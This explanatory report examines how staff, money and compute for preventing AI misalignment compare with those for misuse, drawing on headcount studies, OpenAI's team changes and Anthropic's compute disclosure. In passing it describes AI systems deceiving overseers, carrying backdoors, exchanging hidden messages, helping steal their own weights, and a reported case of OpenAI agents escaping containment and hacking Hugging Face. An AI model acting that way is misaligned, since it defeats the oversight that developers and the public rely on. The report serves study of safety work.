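# How much is spent on preventing AI misalignment compared with AI misuse

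## What counts as preventing misalignment, and what counts as preventing misuse?

Work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) deals mostly with two dangers, misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Companies, philanthropic foundations and governments fund work to prevent both. Several researchers and organisations have tried to measure how much staff, money and computing power goes to each, but they have had to do so from outside the companies, because no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) seems to publish the split.

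The ratio interests people who want to give money or work to whichever risk remains after companies and governments have responded. For this reason, the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, which reviews 34 areas of work and 77 organisations to find where one more dollar or worker would reduce the risk most. People choosing a career face the same question. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, ranks that problem among the most pressing in the world.

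Whether companies already spend several times more on preventing misuse than on preventing misalignment depends heavily on what one counts. If they do, a popular argument for putting spare money into misalignment looks stronger. The argument is roughly that existing measures can deal with most misuse, because societies already know how to stop terrorists and patch software, whereas nobody is sure how to make a very capable system try to do what its makers want. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay by a writer at BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, presents this as a picture of the two risks that most people in the field would agree with, but argues that it hides other problems, such as races between developers.

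### Whose intent is bad?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI, which might confidently give an answer that it knows is wrong but that survives human scrutiny. The paper separates both from mistakes and structural risks. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

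Other papers draw the lines differently, which changes the counts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes alignment as making AI systems act as the developer intends. By that definition, the overloaded power line is also an alignment failure, and much ordinary product testing counts as misalignment work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for accidental or unintended behaviour and "security" for deliberate attacks, so defending a chatbot against manipulative prompts would count as security. It also uses "misuse" for a person who relies on wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even though that involves no ill will.

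Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which companies adopt profitable AI systems to plan their business strategy, while the systems slowly accumulate resources and influence of their own. The owners get what they want, at the expense of people or resources they do not care about. It is hard to attribute the damage to any one party's intent.

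### The jobs behind the words

One example of work to prevent misalignment is amplified oversight, in which developers use AI systems to help people judge answers that are too hard to check unaided. In one version that Shah and colleagues describe, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The aim is to catch subtle errors that the judge would otherwise miss, even when no user is malicious. As an example of work to prevent misuse, OpenAI was hiring a researcher on biological and chemical risks in July 2026, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

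Much of the work against misuse goes under more specific names. Safeguards are measures that block or detect harmful use of a deployed model, such as account bans, limits on access, and classifiers (programs that score a message for likely harm). Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) advertises a job in this area. Content policy covers the rules on what a model may produce and the staff who write and enforce them. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) is an example of such a role.

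Security, in the narrower sense relevant to budgets, protects a developer's systems and model weights from theft, intrusion and sabotage. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. One project Shah and colleagues propose would cut the number of people who can access the weights on their own authority. Engineers would build interfaces that let their colleagues keep developing the model, then harden those interfaces against attack.

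Full-time equivalents (FTEs) and R&D compute come up often as measures. One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount of time split among part-timers. Someone who spends half the week on chemical weapons and half on spam counts as 0.5 FTE for each. R&D compute is the computing power a developer uses to research and train models, rather than to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also separates research and training from inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

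Headcount and compute spending can give very different pictures of the same safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended research problem. Over more than 800 cumulative hours, and using about $18,000 of compute, they recovered 97% of the performance gap that the project set out to close. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. A headcount would record the researchers' work as roughly 0.04 of a working year and omit the agents' more successful work. The $18,000 belongs with R&D compute because the agents, though technically running inference, were doing research.

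### Ordinary harm and catastrophic harm

Classifying spending only by the cause of the risk is not enough, because a company can spend heavily on preventing misuse without spending anything on preventing catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies risks by both cause and severity, and budgets can be classified the same way. Misalignment ranges from ordinary problems, such as a rude chatbot, to catastrophes, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Misuse ranges from spam to a terrorist making a pathogen with a model's help.

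The line between ordinary and severe harm is a matter of judgement. Shah and colleagues exclude any harm that happens regularly, even a fatal car crash, from their "severe" category, and put the permanent destruction of humanity at the other extreme. They leave society to decide the exact threshold. "Ordinary" therefore describes how familiar a harm is and how far it reaches, and an ordinary harm can still be serious.

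Six common activities fall into the grid like this, with a middle row for work that lowers both risks:

| | Ordinary harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Training a model to follow instructions | Interpretability |
| Both risks | | Evaluations for dangerous capabilities; protection of model weights |
| Misuse | Child-safety moderation | A classifier for biological-weapons requests |

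Only the classifier sits comfortably. A person asks for help with a weapon, the program flags the request, and the developer blocks it.

Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest work to classify. Developers typically have people compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed this technique for safety, but that it also makes the product more helpful to customers, and they see no clear boundary between safety and capability research. An estimate of spending on misalignment will be large if it includes all such training, which is part of how developers make a chatbot, and may be very small if it excludes it. The same stage of training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which Shah and colleagues list under misuse.

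Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Shah and colleagues place it under misalignment because it might expose a system that only appears aligned when people test it, though they call the research nascent and say it has not yet enabled such uses. Interpretability tools can also help prevent misuse. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. The hiring post *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* describes a Safeguards team that builds probes and classifiers to run over every conversation with Opus, one of the company's Claude models. The team's aim is to keep Claude from helping people with dangerous projects. Spending on these probes would therefore count toward misalignment if classified by technique, but toward misuse if classified by purpose.

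Evaluations for dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind classes them under misuse in its plan, reasoning that a model without the capability needs no safeguards. But the plan also uses capability tests for misalignment, to argue that a current model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. A single salary can pay for both evaluations and misuse prevention. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* job combines designing evaluations of what models can do with devising ways to stop misuse in what they write.

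Protecting a model's weights from thieves looks like misuse prevention. Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company, and good security would help against that too.

Child-safety moderation counts as preventing misuse when an adult is trying to get abusive material out of a model. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design* describes a wider job that includes age checks and rules on adult content. A twelve-year-old who comes across adult material has not misused the model. Such work is usually counted as preventing misuse only because it shares tools and managers with misuse work, and anyone counting carefully would say so.

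### How much of the work is shared?

Shared work lowers both risks. It includes monitoring, securing model weights, and robustness research (making models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs). In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that there is so much shared work that people should drop the distinction between misalignment and misuse altogether. He expects that as AI systems become agents, a person who misuses one will tell it to carry out a task by itself, and what follows will look much the same as if the system had decided to do the task on its own.

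Ngo's technical examples each pair a misalignment problem with a similar misuse problem. Monitoring an AI's behaviour and monitoring a user's conversations with it need much of the same infrastructure. A deceptive model that switches to a different policy at some point resembles a model with a backdoor, which behaves badly when given a particular input. Hidden messages that one AI uses to make another misbehave resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's restrictions. He would rather researchers think about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of them.

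Ngo offered the talk as a provocation, and his analogies only partly support his argument, since similar problems can still need separate teams. Shah and colleagues separate misuse and misalignment because measures against bad human actors differ significantly from measures against bad AI actors, although they list monitoring and access control for both. The two sides disagree about how much of the work is shared, and neither measures it.

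Some work reduces one risk while increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to give out hazardous information when someone asks for it. Training it to be harmless counteracts this, but users keep finding ways around that training. To reduce the danger that people misuse a system that does what it is told, they propose robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance. If they are right, alignment research can increase the risk of misuse, an effect that a headcount of researchers does not measure.

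### Three rules for counting

Anyone who computes a ratio has to either leave out work that addresses both risks, split it between them, or count it in full on both sides.

Suppose a safety team has 100 people. Ten work only on misalignment, studying whether models deceive their overseers. Forty work only on misuse. The remaining 50 build monitoring systems, run capability evaluations and protect the model weights, which helps prevent both.

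| Rule for the 50 shared staff | Misalignment | Misuse | Misuse staff per misalignment worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Split them evenly | 35 | 65 | 1.9 |
| Count them on both sides | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |

The ratio of misuse work to misalignment work has fallen from 4 to 1.5, although everyone is doing the same work as before. The even split of the shared effort is a guess. If four-fifths of that effort serves misalignment, the team divides 50 to 50 between misalignment and misuse. If four-fifths serves misuse, it divides 20 to 80 and the ratio returns to 4. The larger the shared group, the more the ratio depends on the judgment of whoever divides it.

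The severity of the harms counted can matter just as much. Suppose that 30 of the 40 misuse staff deal with spam, fraud and child safety, and that everyone else on the team works on catastrophic harm. Across all harms, the team has four times as many people working only on misuse as only on misalignment. For catastrophic harm alone, it has ten of each, and the ratio is 1 whether one leaves the shared staff out, splits them evenly or counts them twice.

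Each way of counting shared work suits a different question. Splitting it between the two risks is the natural choice for a budget, because the parts add up to the 100 people on the payroll. Leaving it out shows how many specialists work on each risk alone. Counting it in full on both sides comes closest to addressing which risk is left over, since a monitoring system that catches misaligned behaviour does so whichever budget paid for it. But this method overstates the work on both sides, because shared work rarely helps with both risks equally, and its total of 150 can't be read as shares of a team of 100.

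### Why "AI safety" totals rarely answer the question

Most published counts apply none of these rules because they were designed to measure something else. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on "safe AI development", which they define as building systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from either misuse or accidents. They assigned each paper to the single category that fit it best, and most of the categories are techniques, such as robustness or interpretability. These categories work well for mapping research, but they don't separate misuse from misalignment. A paper on robustness, for example, may be about jailbreaks or about a model that goes wrong on its own in an unfamiliar situation.

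The same goes for headcounts. Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 FTEs in 2025. When a reader asked whether his analysis covered only misalignment or also other risks such as misuse, he replied that the technical organisations on his list cover both. He said the largest share of their staff works on empirical topics such as the alignment of language models, jailbreaks and robustness. Even his breakdown by category can't give the ratio, because one of the biggest categories combines research on overseeing very capable models with research on jailbreaks. It is a mistake to quote his total as the number of people working on misalignment, but an easy one to make because many people use "AI safety" and "alignment" interchangeably.

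Another reader asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, how many people work on each risk, with misalignment and misuse counted separately. Todd answered that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster, but that these were unpublished.

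## How many people work on AI safety, and on which risk?

The most detailed public headcount is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, as 80,000 Hours has not published its newer estimates. McAleese estimated that in September 2025 about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety work, meaning research on AI systems themselves, and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier, he had estimated 300 and 100.

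### From a list of organisations to a growth curve

McAleese compiled a list of organisations, partly with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results. For each organisation he recorded the founding year and estimated the number of FTEs. He checked its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the names on them, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His technical list has 67 active organisations with a total of 604 FTEs. Most are small, and a typical university group has between 3 and 10. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, with 31.

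He then plotted the total for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve. An exponential curve fits best for technical staff, whose number grows 21% a year and so doubles roughly every three and a half years. The number of technical organisations grows slightly faster, at 24% a year. A straight line fits well for non-technical staff, and he estimates that their number grows about 30% a year.

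These growth rates depend on McAleese's shortcut of giving each organisation its 2025 staff count in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, with 30 FTEs in 2025, therefore also has 30 in 2010, the year it started. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI then, while the graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that the graph was too high and blamed the shortcut. Because each organisation's staff count stays constant, the total rises only when somebody founds a new one. The 21% therefore mostly measures how fast people have been starting organisations, and doesn't show whether existing ones such as Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring.

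This also weakens another reader's comparison. The reader noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine-learning papers published each year roughly doubles every two years. They inferred that research on making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year, faster than safety research. That may well be true, but a growth rate that ignores hiring can't establish it.

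The doubling of technical staff since 2022 is also uncertain, because the newer list covers more organisations. In McAleese's 2025 list, the organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, not 300. Growth from 386 to 604 is 56%, or about 16% a year. True growth is probably higher, since many of those organisations must have been smaller in 2022. On the other hand, the 2022 list had a row of about 80 independent researchers, academics and others outside the named organisations, which the 2025 list lacks.

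The meaning of "AI safety" may also have shifted. In 2022 McAleese defined it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and gave "AI alignment" as another name for it. The 2025 list includes a category for AI security and a large one that includes research on jailbreaks, so the figures in the two posts are not comparable as counts of people working on misalignment.

### Sorting the staff by risk

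McAleese puts each organisation on the technical list into a single category of research. Some of the categories point clearly enough to misalignment or misuse. Sorting his 604 active FTEs that way gives this result:

| Most likely risk | Categories, with FTEs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Interpretability (122), reinforcement-learning safety (29), AI control (11), multi-agent alignment (11), agent foundations (8), five small categories (13) | 194 | 32% |
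| Misuse | AI security (21) | 21 | 3% |
| Unclear | Miscellaneous (190), evaluations (100), safety of large language models (82), interdisciplinary (10), forecasting (5), lock-in (2) | 389 | 64% |

AI control means methods for keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Agent foundations is mathematical theory about systems that pursue goals. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and the usual safety worry is that the system learns to get the reward in ways nobody intended.

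Among the staff whose risk is reasonably clear, about nine work on misalignment for every one who works on misuse. But the risk is unclear for 389 people, almost two-thirds of the staff. Depending on which risk they work on, the true ratio could be anywhere from 28 to 1 in favor of misalignment to 2 to 1 in favor of misuse.

The unclear group is unlikely to be all misalignment or all misuse, since the miscellaneous category mixes oversight research with work on jailbreaks. Misalignment is ahead of misuse if at least 28% of the unclear group belongs to it, and the share is probably that high.

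But the answer depends heavily on interpretability, which accounts for 122 of the 194 people in the misalignment row. Some of that research also helps against misuse, as Anthropic's probes do. Moving the whole category to the unclear group leaves 72 people on misalignment and 21 on misuse, with 511 unassigned. For misalignment to still have more people than misuse, 45% of the unassigned staff would have to work on it, and it is much less obvious that they do.

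Giving every organisation just one category also makes it hard to divide staff between the two risks. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are under interpretability, all 15 of OpenAI's under the safety of language models, and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under miscellaneous. The evaluations category consists of the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Half of its 100 FTEs are at the institute, so a single judgement about which risk the institute works on could move 50 FTEs from one risk to the other. MATS, which has 20 FTEs in the miscellaneous category, trains researchers, so its staff's effect on either risk depends on what the trainees go on to study.

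The list also covers mainly people outside the frontier developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta together account for 90 of the 604, or 15%. The other 85% work at non-profits, universities, start-ups and government bodies. Even an accurate breakdown by risk would therefore mostly reflect how people outside these four companies divide their time, and the companies may divide theirs quite differently.

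The 500 non-technical staff cannot be split by risk. McAleese sorts their organisations mostly by activity, such as research, governance or advocacy, and people who draft rules for powerful models usually have both risks in mind. The largest of these organisations are the European AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40.

### Who is missing from the list?

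Several readers thought the numbers were too low, especially for the developers. One was surprised to see so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, while the list has 30. McAleese replied that he had used the companies' research agendas and publications to count teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which could add up to a lot of full-time equivalents.

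A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed at 10 FTEs, estimated that it had 18. His more basic objection was that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while plenty of academics do similar research without using the label. He said Chinese groups in particular were missing, including some that do use it. McAleese accepted the point about labels and gave the example of a researcher who divides their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods, whom the count leaves out entirely.

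The list also has errors that make the count too high. A reader noticed that it included Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called it a mistake and removed the duplicate. Apart now has one row with 30 FTEs, and the active total has gone from 620 to 604. The list also counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a non-technical organisation. Someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the risks from very advanced AI, and the rest covered a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for each organisation and might have guessed too high.

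One reader argued that McAleese's whole total is too low because his estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was over 100. The reader suggested that McAleese discovers people each year who had already been in the field for some time, in which case the current list is also missing people. The reader inferred from the size of past revisions that McAleese was undercounting by 50 to 100%, which would put the true number of technical FTEs at roughly 900 to 1,200.

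McAleese said he revised his figures because he had added organisations, as the reader suspected, and because he had changed his model. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size. The shortcut that replaced this assumption raises the 2016 figure even if nobody has found any more people, so the 50 to 100% is probably too high to infer from the revisions alone.

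The estimate for 2022 is a better test, because organisations had less time to grow between the estimate and the present. It rose from 300 to 386, or 29%, though some of that increase still comes from the change of model. Corrections from insiders would also raise the counts, by at least a third for Google DeepMind and by 80% for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. An undercount seems very likely, but this evidence is too limited to establish its size.

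### Safety staff at four developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI declined to give Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson statistics on their staff, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to look for their safety staff from outside. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%. These figures appear in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026).

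Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety-related work. Olson's examples of such work are making AI tools follow human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. Only the work on human values is clearly about misalignment. Security mostly protects against hostile outsiders, and a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions does harm without anyone intending it. Olson doesn't break the 373 staff down by type of work, so the figure can't be used to calculate a ratio of misuse staff to misalignment staff.

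The search was deliberately broad. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties. Bug-bounty participants are usually outsiders rewarded for reporting flaws, so they probably don't work full time on safety at OpenAI. But the search must also have missed employees who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety, as Olson acknowledges.

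OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said that it embeds safety in all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies have an interest in a higher number and could settle the matter by publishing one. Their objection is still plausible, because an engineer on a product team who builds monitoring into the product may spend most of the week on safety.

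McAleese had only 40 FTEs for Anthropic six months earlier. Anthropic may have hired some people in between, but the main reason for the difference is probably scope. He looked for full-time research teams, while Glass.ai also looked for people who keep products secure and protect their users. Replacing his 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 raises his technical total from 604 to about 890. This is close to the low end of what his reader inferred but doesn't confirm it, because much of the increase comes from counting kinds of work that McAleese deliberately left out.

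The average of 3.4% also hides differences between the companies. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an unsigned article that discusses the column, gives Anthropic about 1,500 employees. If that is right, Anthropic's 119 safety staff are about 8% of its workforce, and the other three companies have 254 among roughly 9,500 people, or under 3%. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives OpenAI about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three. These figures are weak evidence because they are not in the column and the summary gives no source for them. The figure of 200 is also far above McAleese's 15.

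The share of a company's employees who work on safety can fall without any reduction in safety work. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. If the number of safety staff stayed the same, their share would fall by almost half.

### What does 80,000 Hours estimate?

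80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". An earlier 80,000 Hours profile estimated that 400 people worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research. The profile estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but called that number highly uncertain.

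Two other statements from 80,000 Hours are less precise. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) estimated that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include more than misalignment, since the article also discusses groups that use AI to seize power. In the exchange about unpublished estimates, Todd said he was fairly confident that the number for misalignment alone was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Read literally, that is at least twice the guide's figure, but he was giving an order of magnitude from his knowledge of the organisations, so perhaps it shouldn't be read that literally.

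The guide's figure for alignment and control is close to McAleese's total of 1,100, but the two aren't comparable, because his total includes work on misuse and several hundred people in policy and advocacy. The sorting above puts 194 of his FTEs in technical work on misalignment, or 583 if every unclear FTE is included. Reaching 1,000 would require adding people he missed, non-technical staff, or developers' employees outside dedicated research teams.

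The guide puts the number of people working on many other risks in the tens, and Todd likewise said that many of the other key risks get less attention than misalignment. The guide doesn't specify which risks it means, but it would be odd to include misuse, since Anthropic and OpenAI hire people specifically to prevent it. If misuse were included, many times more people would work on misalignment than on misuse, which is the reverse of the claim that companies spend several times more on misuse.

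80,000 Hours is interested in people who concentrate on the most severe risks, so it would probably not count an employee who bans fraudsters or blocks abusive images. AI developers still pay such employees, along with the rest of their safeguards and security staff. Misalignment could therefore have the most specialists in the AI safety community while misuse has the most employees at the companies.

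The guide also estimates that there are probably under 10,000 human researchers working on frontier AI. Its 1,000 people on alignment and control would be equivalent to a tenth or more of that number, much higher than Olson's 3.4%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Olson's denominator includes salespeople and lawyers, and the guide's 1,000 includes people who don't work for a frontier developer.

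### OpenAI's changing teams

OpenAI's safety staff are particularly hard to count by team because the company has repeatedly closed, merged and renamed its teams. The clearest example of a misalignment team was Superalignment, which OpenAI announced in 2023 to work out how to keep smarter-than-human AI systems safe. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, said it had about 20 people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI shut the team down, saying it would integrate the group more deeply into its other research.

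Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known to be concerned about safety who had recently left OpenAI. Five of them came from Superalignment, about a quarter of the team if Leike's figure is right. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The remaining members may have continued the same research in other teams, but an outsider counting the people on a dedicated misalignment team would have seen the number fall from 20 to zero.

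The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, covered both risks. Its framework dealt with cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that act autonomously. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team lost two heads in nine months. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

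Even so, OpenAI still had a Preparedness team in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called the cuts part of a streamlining process before its planned stock-market listing. If the report is accurate, anyone counting preparedness staff would now have to identify them individually, and the word "cuts" suggests there may be fewer of them.

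That same month, OpenAI reorganised the leadership of its safety teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and that Saachi Jain would replace him for the time being. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a new vice-president in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it was important to integrate safety work with the development of new models and give it an earlier role in decisions. Integration could make safety work more effective, but it also makes the work harder to count, for the reason Anthropic gave Olson.

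A team's name can also be misleading. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Its members moved to other jobs in the company, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist". Intelligibberish presents this as a loss of safety staff, but the team's task was to make sure that the company's work benefited humanity, which is much broader than making a model do what its developers intend. A search of job titles for the word "alignment" would therefore have wrongly counted these seven people as working on misalignment.

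The most recent departures did involve misalignment research. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had played a key part in investigating how the company's own agents escaped containment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the incident from outside. He said managers had cited how he communicated with METR as a reason for firing him, but he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

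OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Neither side has published enough to show who is right.

In the same period David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His concerns don't fall clearly under misalignment. According to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk and objects to how OpenAI handles more mundane dangers.

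News outlets report departures like these but seldom report new hires, so a list of departures can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff is shrinking. The company told Olson in March 2026 that its safety teams were large and growing. How much three dismissals matter also depends on how many safety staff there were before, since three people would be a fifth of the 15 FTEs on McAleese's list but under 1% of the 373 that Glass.ai found across four companies. OpenAI also said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, whose staff would do some of the same work but wouldn't be counted as OpenAI employees.

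## How much computing power do frontier developers give to safety research?

Headcounts leave out compute, a frontier developer's biggest expense, and the research that AI agents do. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Indian Express. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July had gone to safety work. This figure covers only one week at one company, but Anthropic measured it internally, whereas McAleese and Glass.ai had to estimate staff numbers from public information.

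The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post about the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Five days before the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together. Outsiders could check such a slowdown partly by tracking how developers use their compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

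### What did Anthropic count as safety?

The sample week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026. The 6% is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute, so the total excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests. It probably also excludes the compute used to run misuse classifiers on customers' conversations, since that is inference rather than research. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work. Alignment and most interpretability research are about misalignment, but evaluations can address either risk, so the 6% doesn't measure misalignment's share.

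Some projects make a model both safer and more capable. Soni reports for Reuters that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced the two equally, and for that reason called its figures conservative. How much this rule lowers safety's share depends on how much such work there is. Suppose that out of every 100 units of R&D compute, 6 mainly advance safety, 10 advance safety and capability equally, and 84 mainly advance capability. Safety's share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if the 10 units were split evenly, and 16% if they were counted entirely as safety. The 10 is invented, and the real amount could be much smaller or larger.

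Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, using an even stricter definition of safety work. They would count a project as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, seems to count a project as safety work if it helps safety a lot and capabilities a little. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the safety share for the same week in July might have been below 6%.

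Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, have a good reason to be strict. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape a limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities research through. The same strictness is a problem when measuring how much safety research a company does, because every doubtful project counted as capabilities makes the safety effort look smaller than it is.

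One week is also a short sample. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week, and the company's other research uses 94, including 50 for a large training run. Safety's share of R&D compute is 6%. When the training run ends and its chips are moved to serving customers, that share rises to 12%, although safety researchers are using no more compute than before. Showing whether July was typical would take a series of such measurements.

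Dean and Larsen describe how a company could measure the split of its computing power between capabilities and other work. It would log every job on its chips, recording the owner, the hours used, and the code and data. Since a company uses several kinds of chip, it would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware sat idle. About every two weeks, it would publish the result with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

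Even this might not measure safety research very precisely. Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of all compute, the error would be larger than the share that a company like Anthropic uses for safety research. An error that large may be tolerable for checking whether capabilities research has fallen from two-thirds of compute to one-fifth, which is what they want to verify, but it would be too large to distinguish a company that gives 4% of its compute to safety from one that gives 8%.

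### Two readings of the 12%

Anthropic's post also contains a figure of 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and The Indian Express take it to be safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, meaning research that AI agents carry out. So do Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead presents it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-led research, whether or not that research was about safety.

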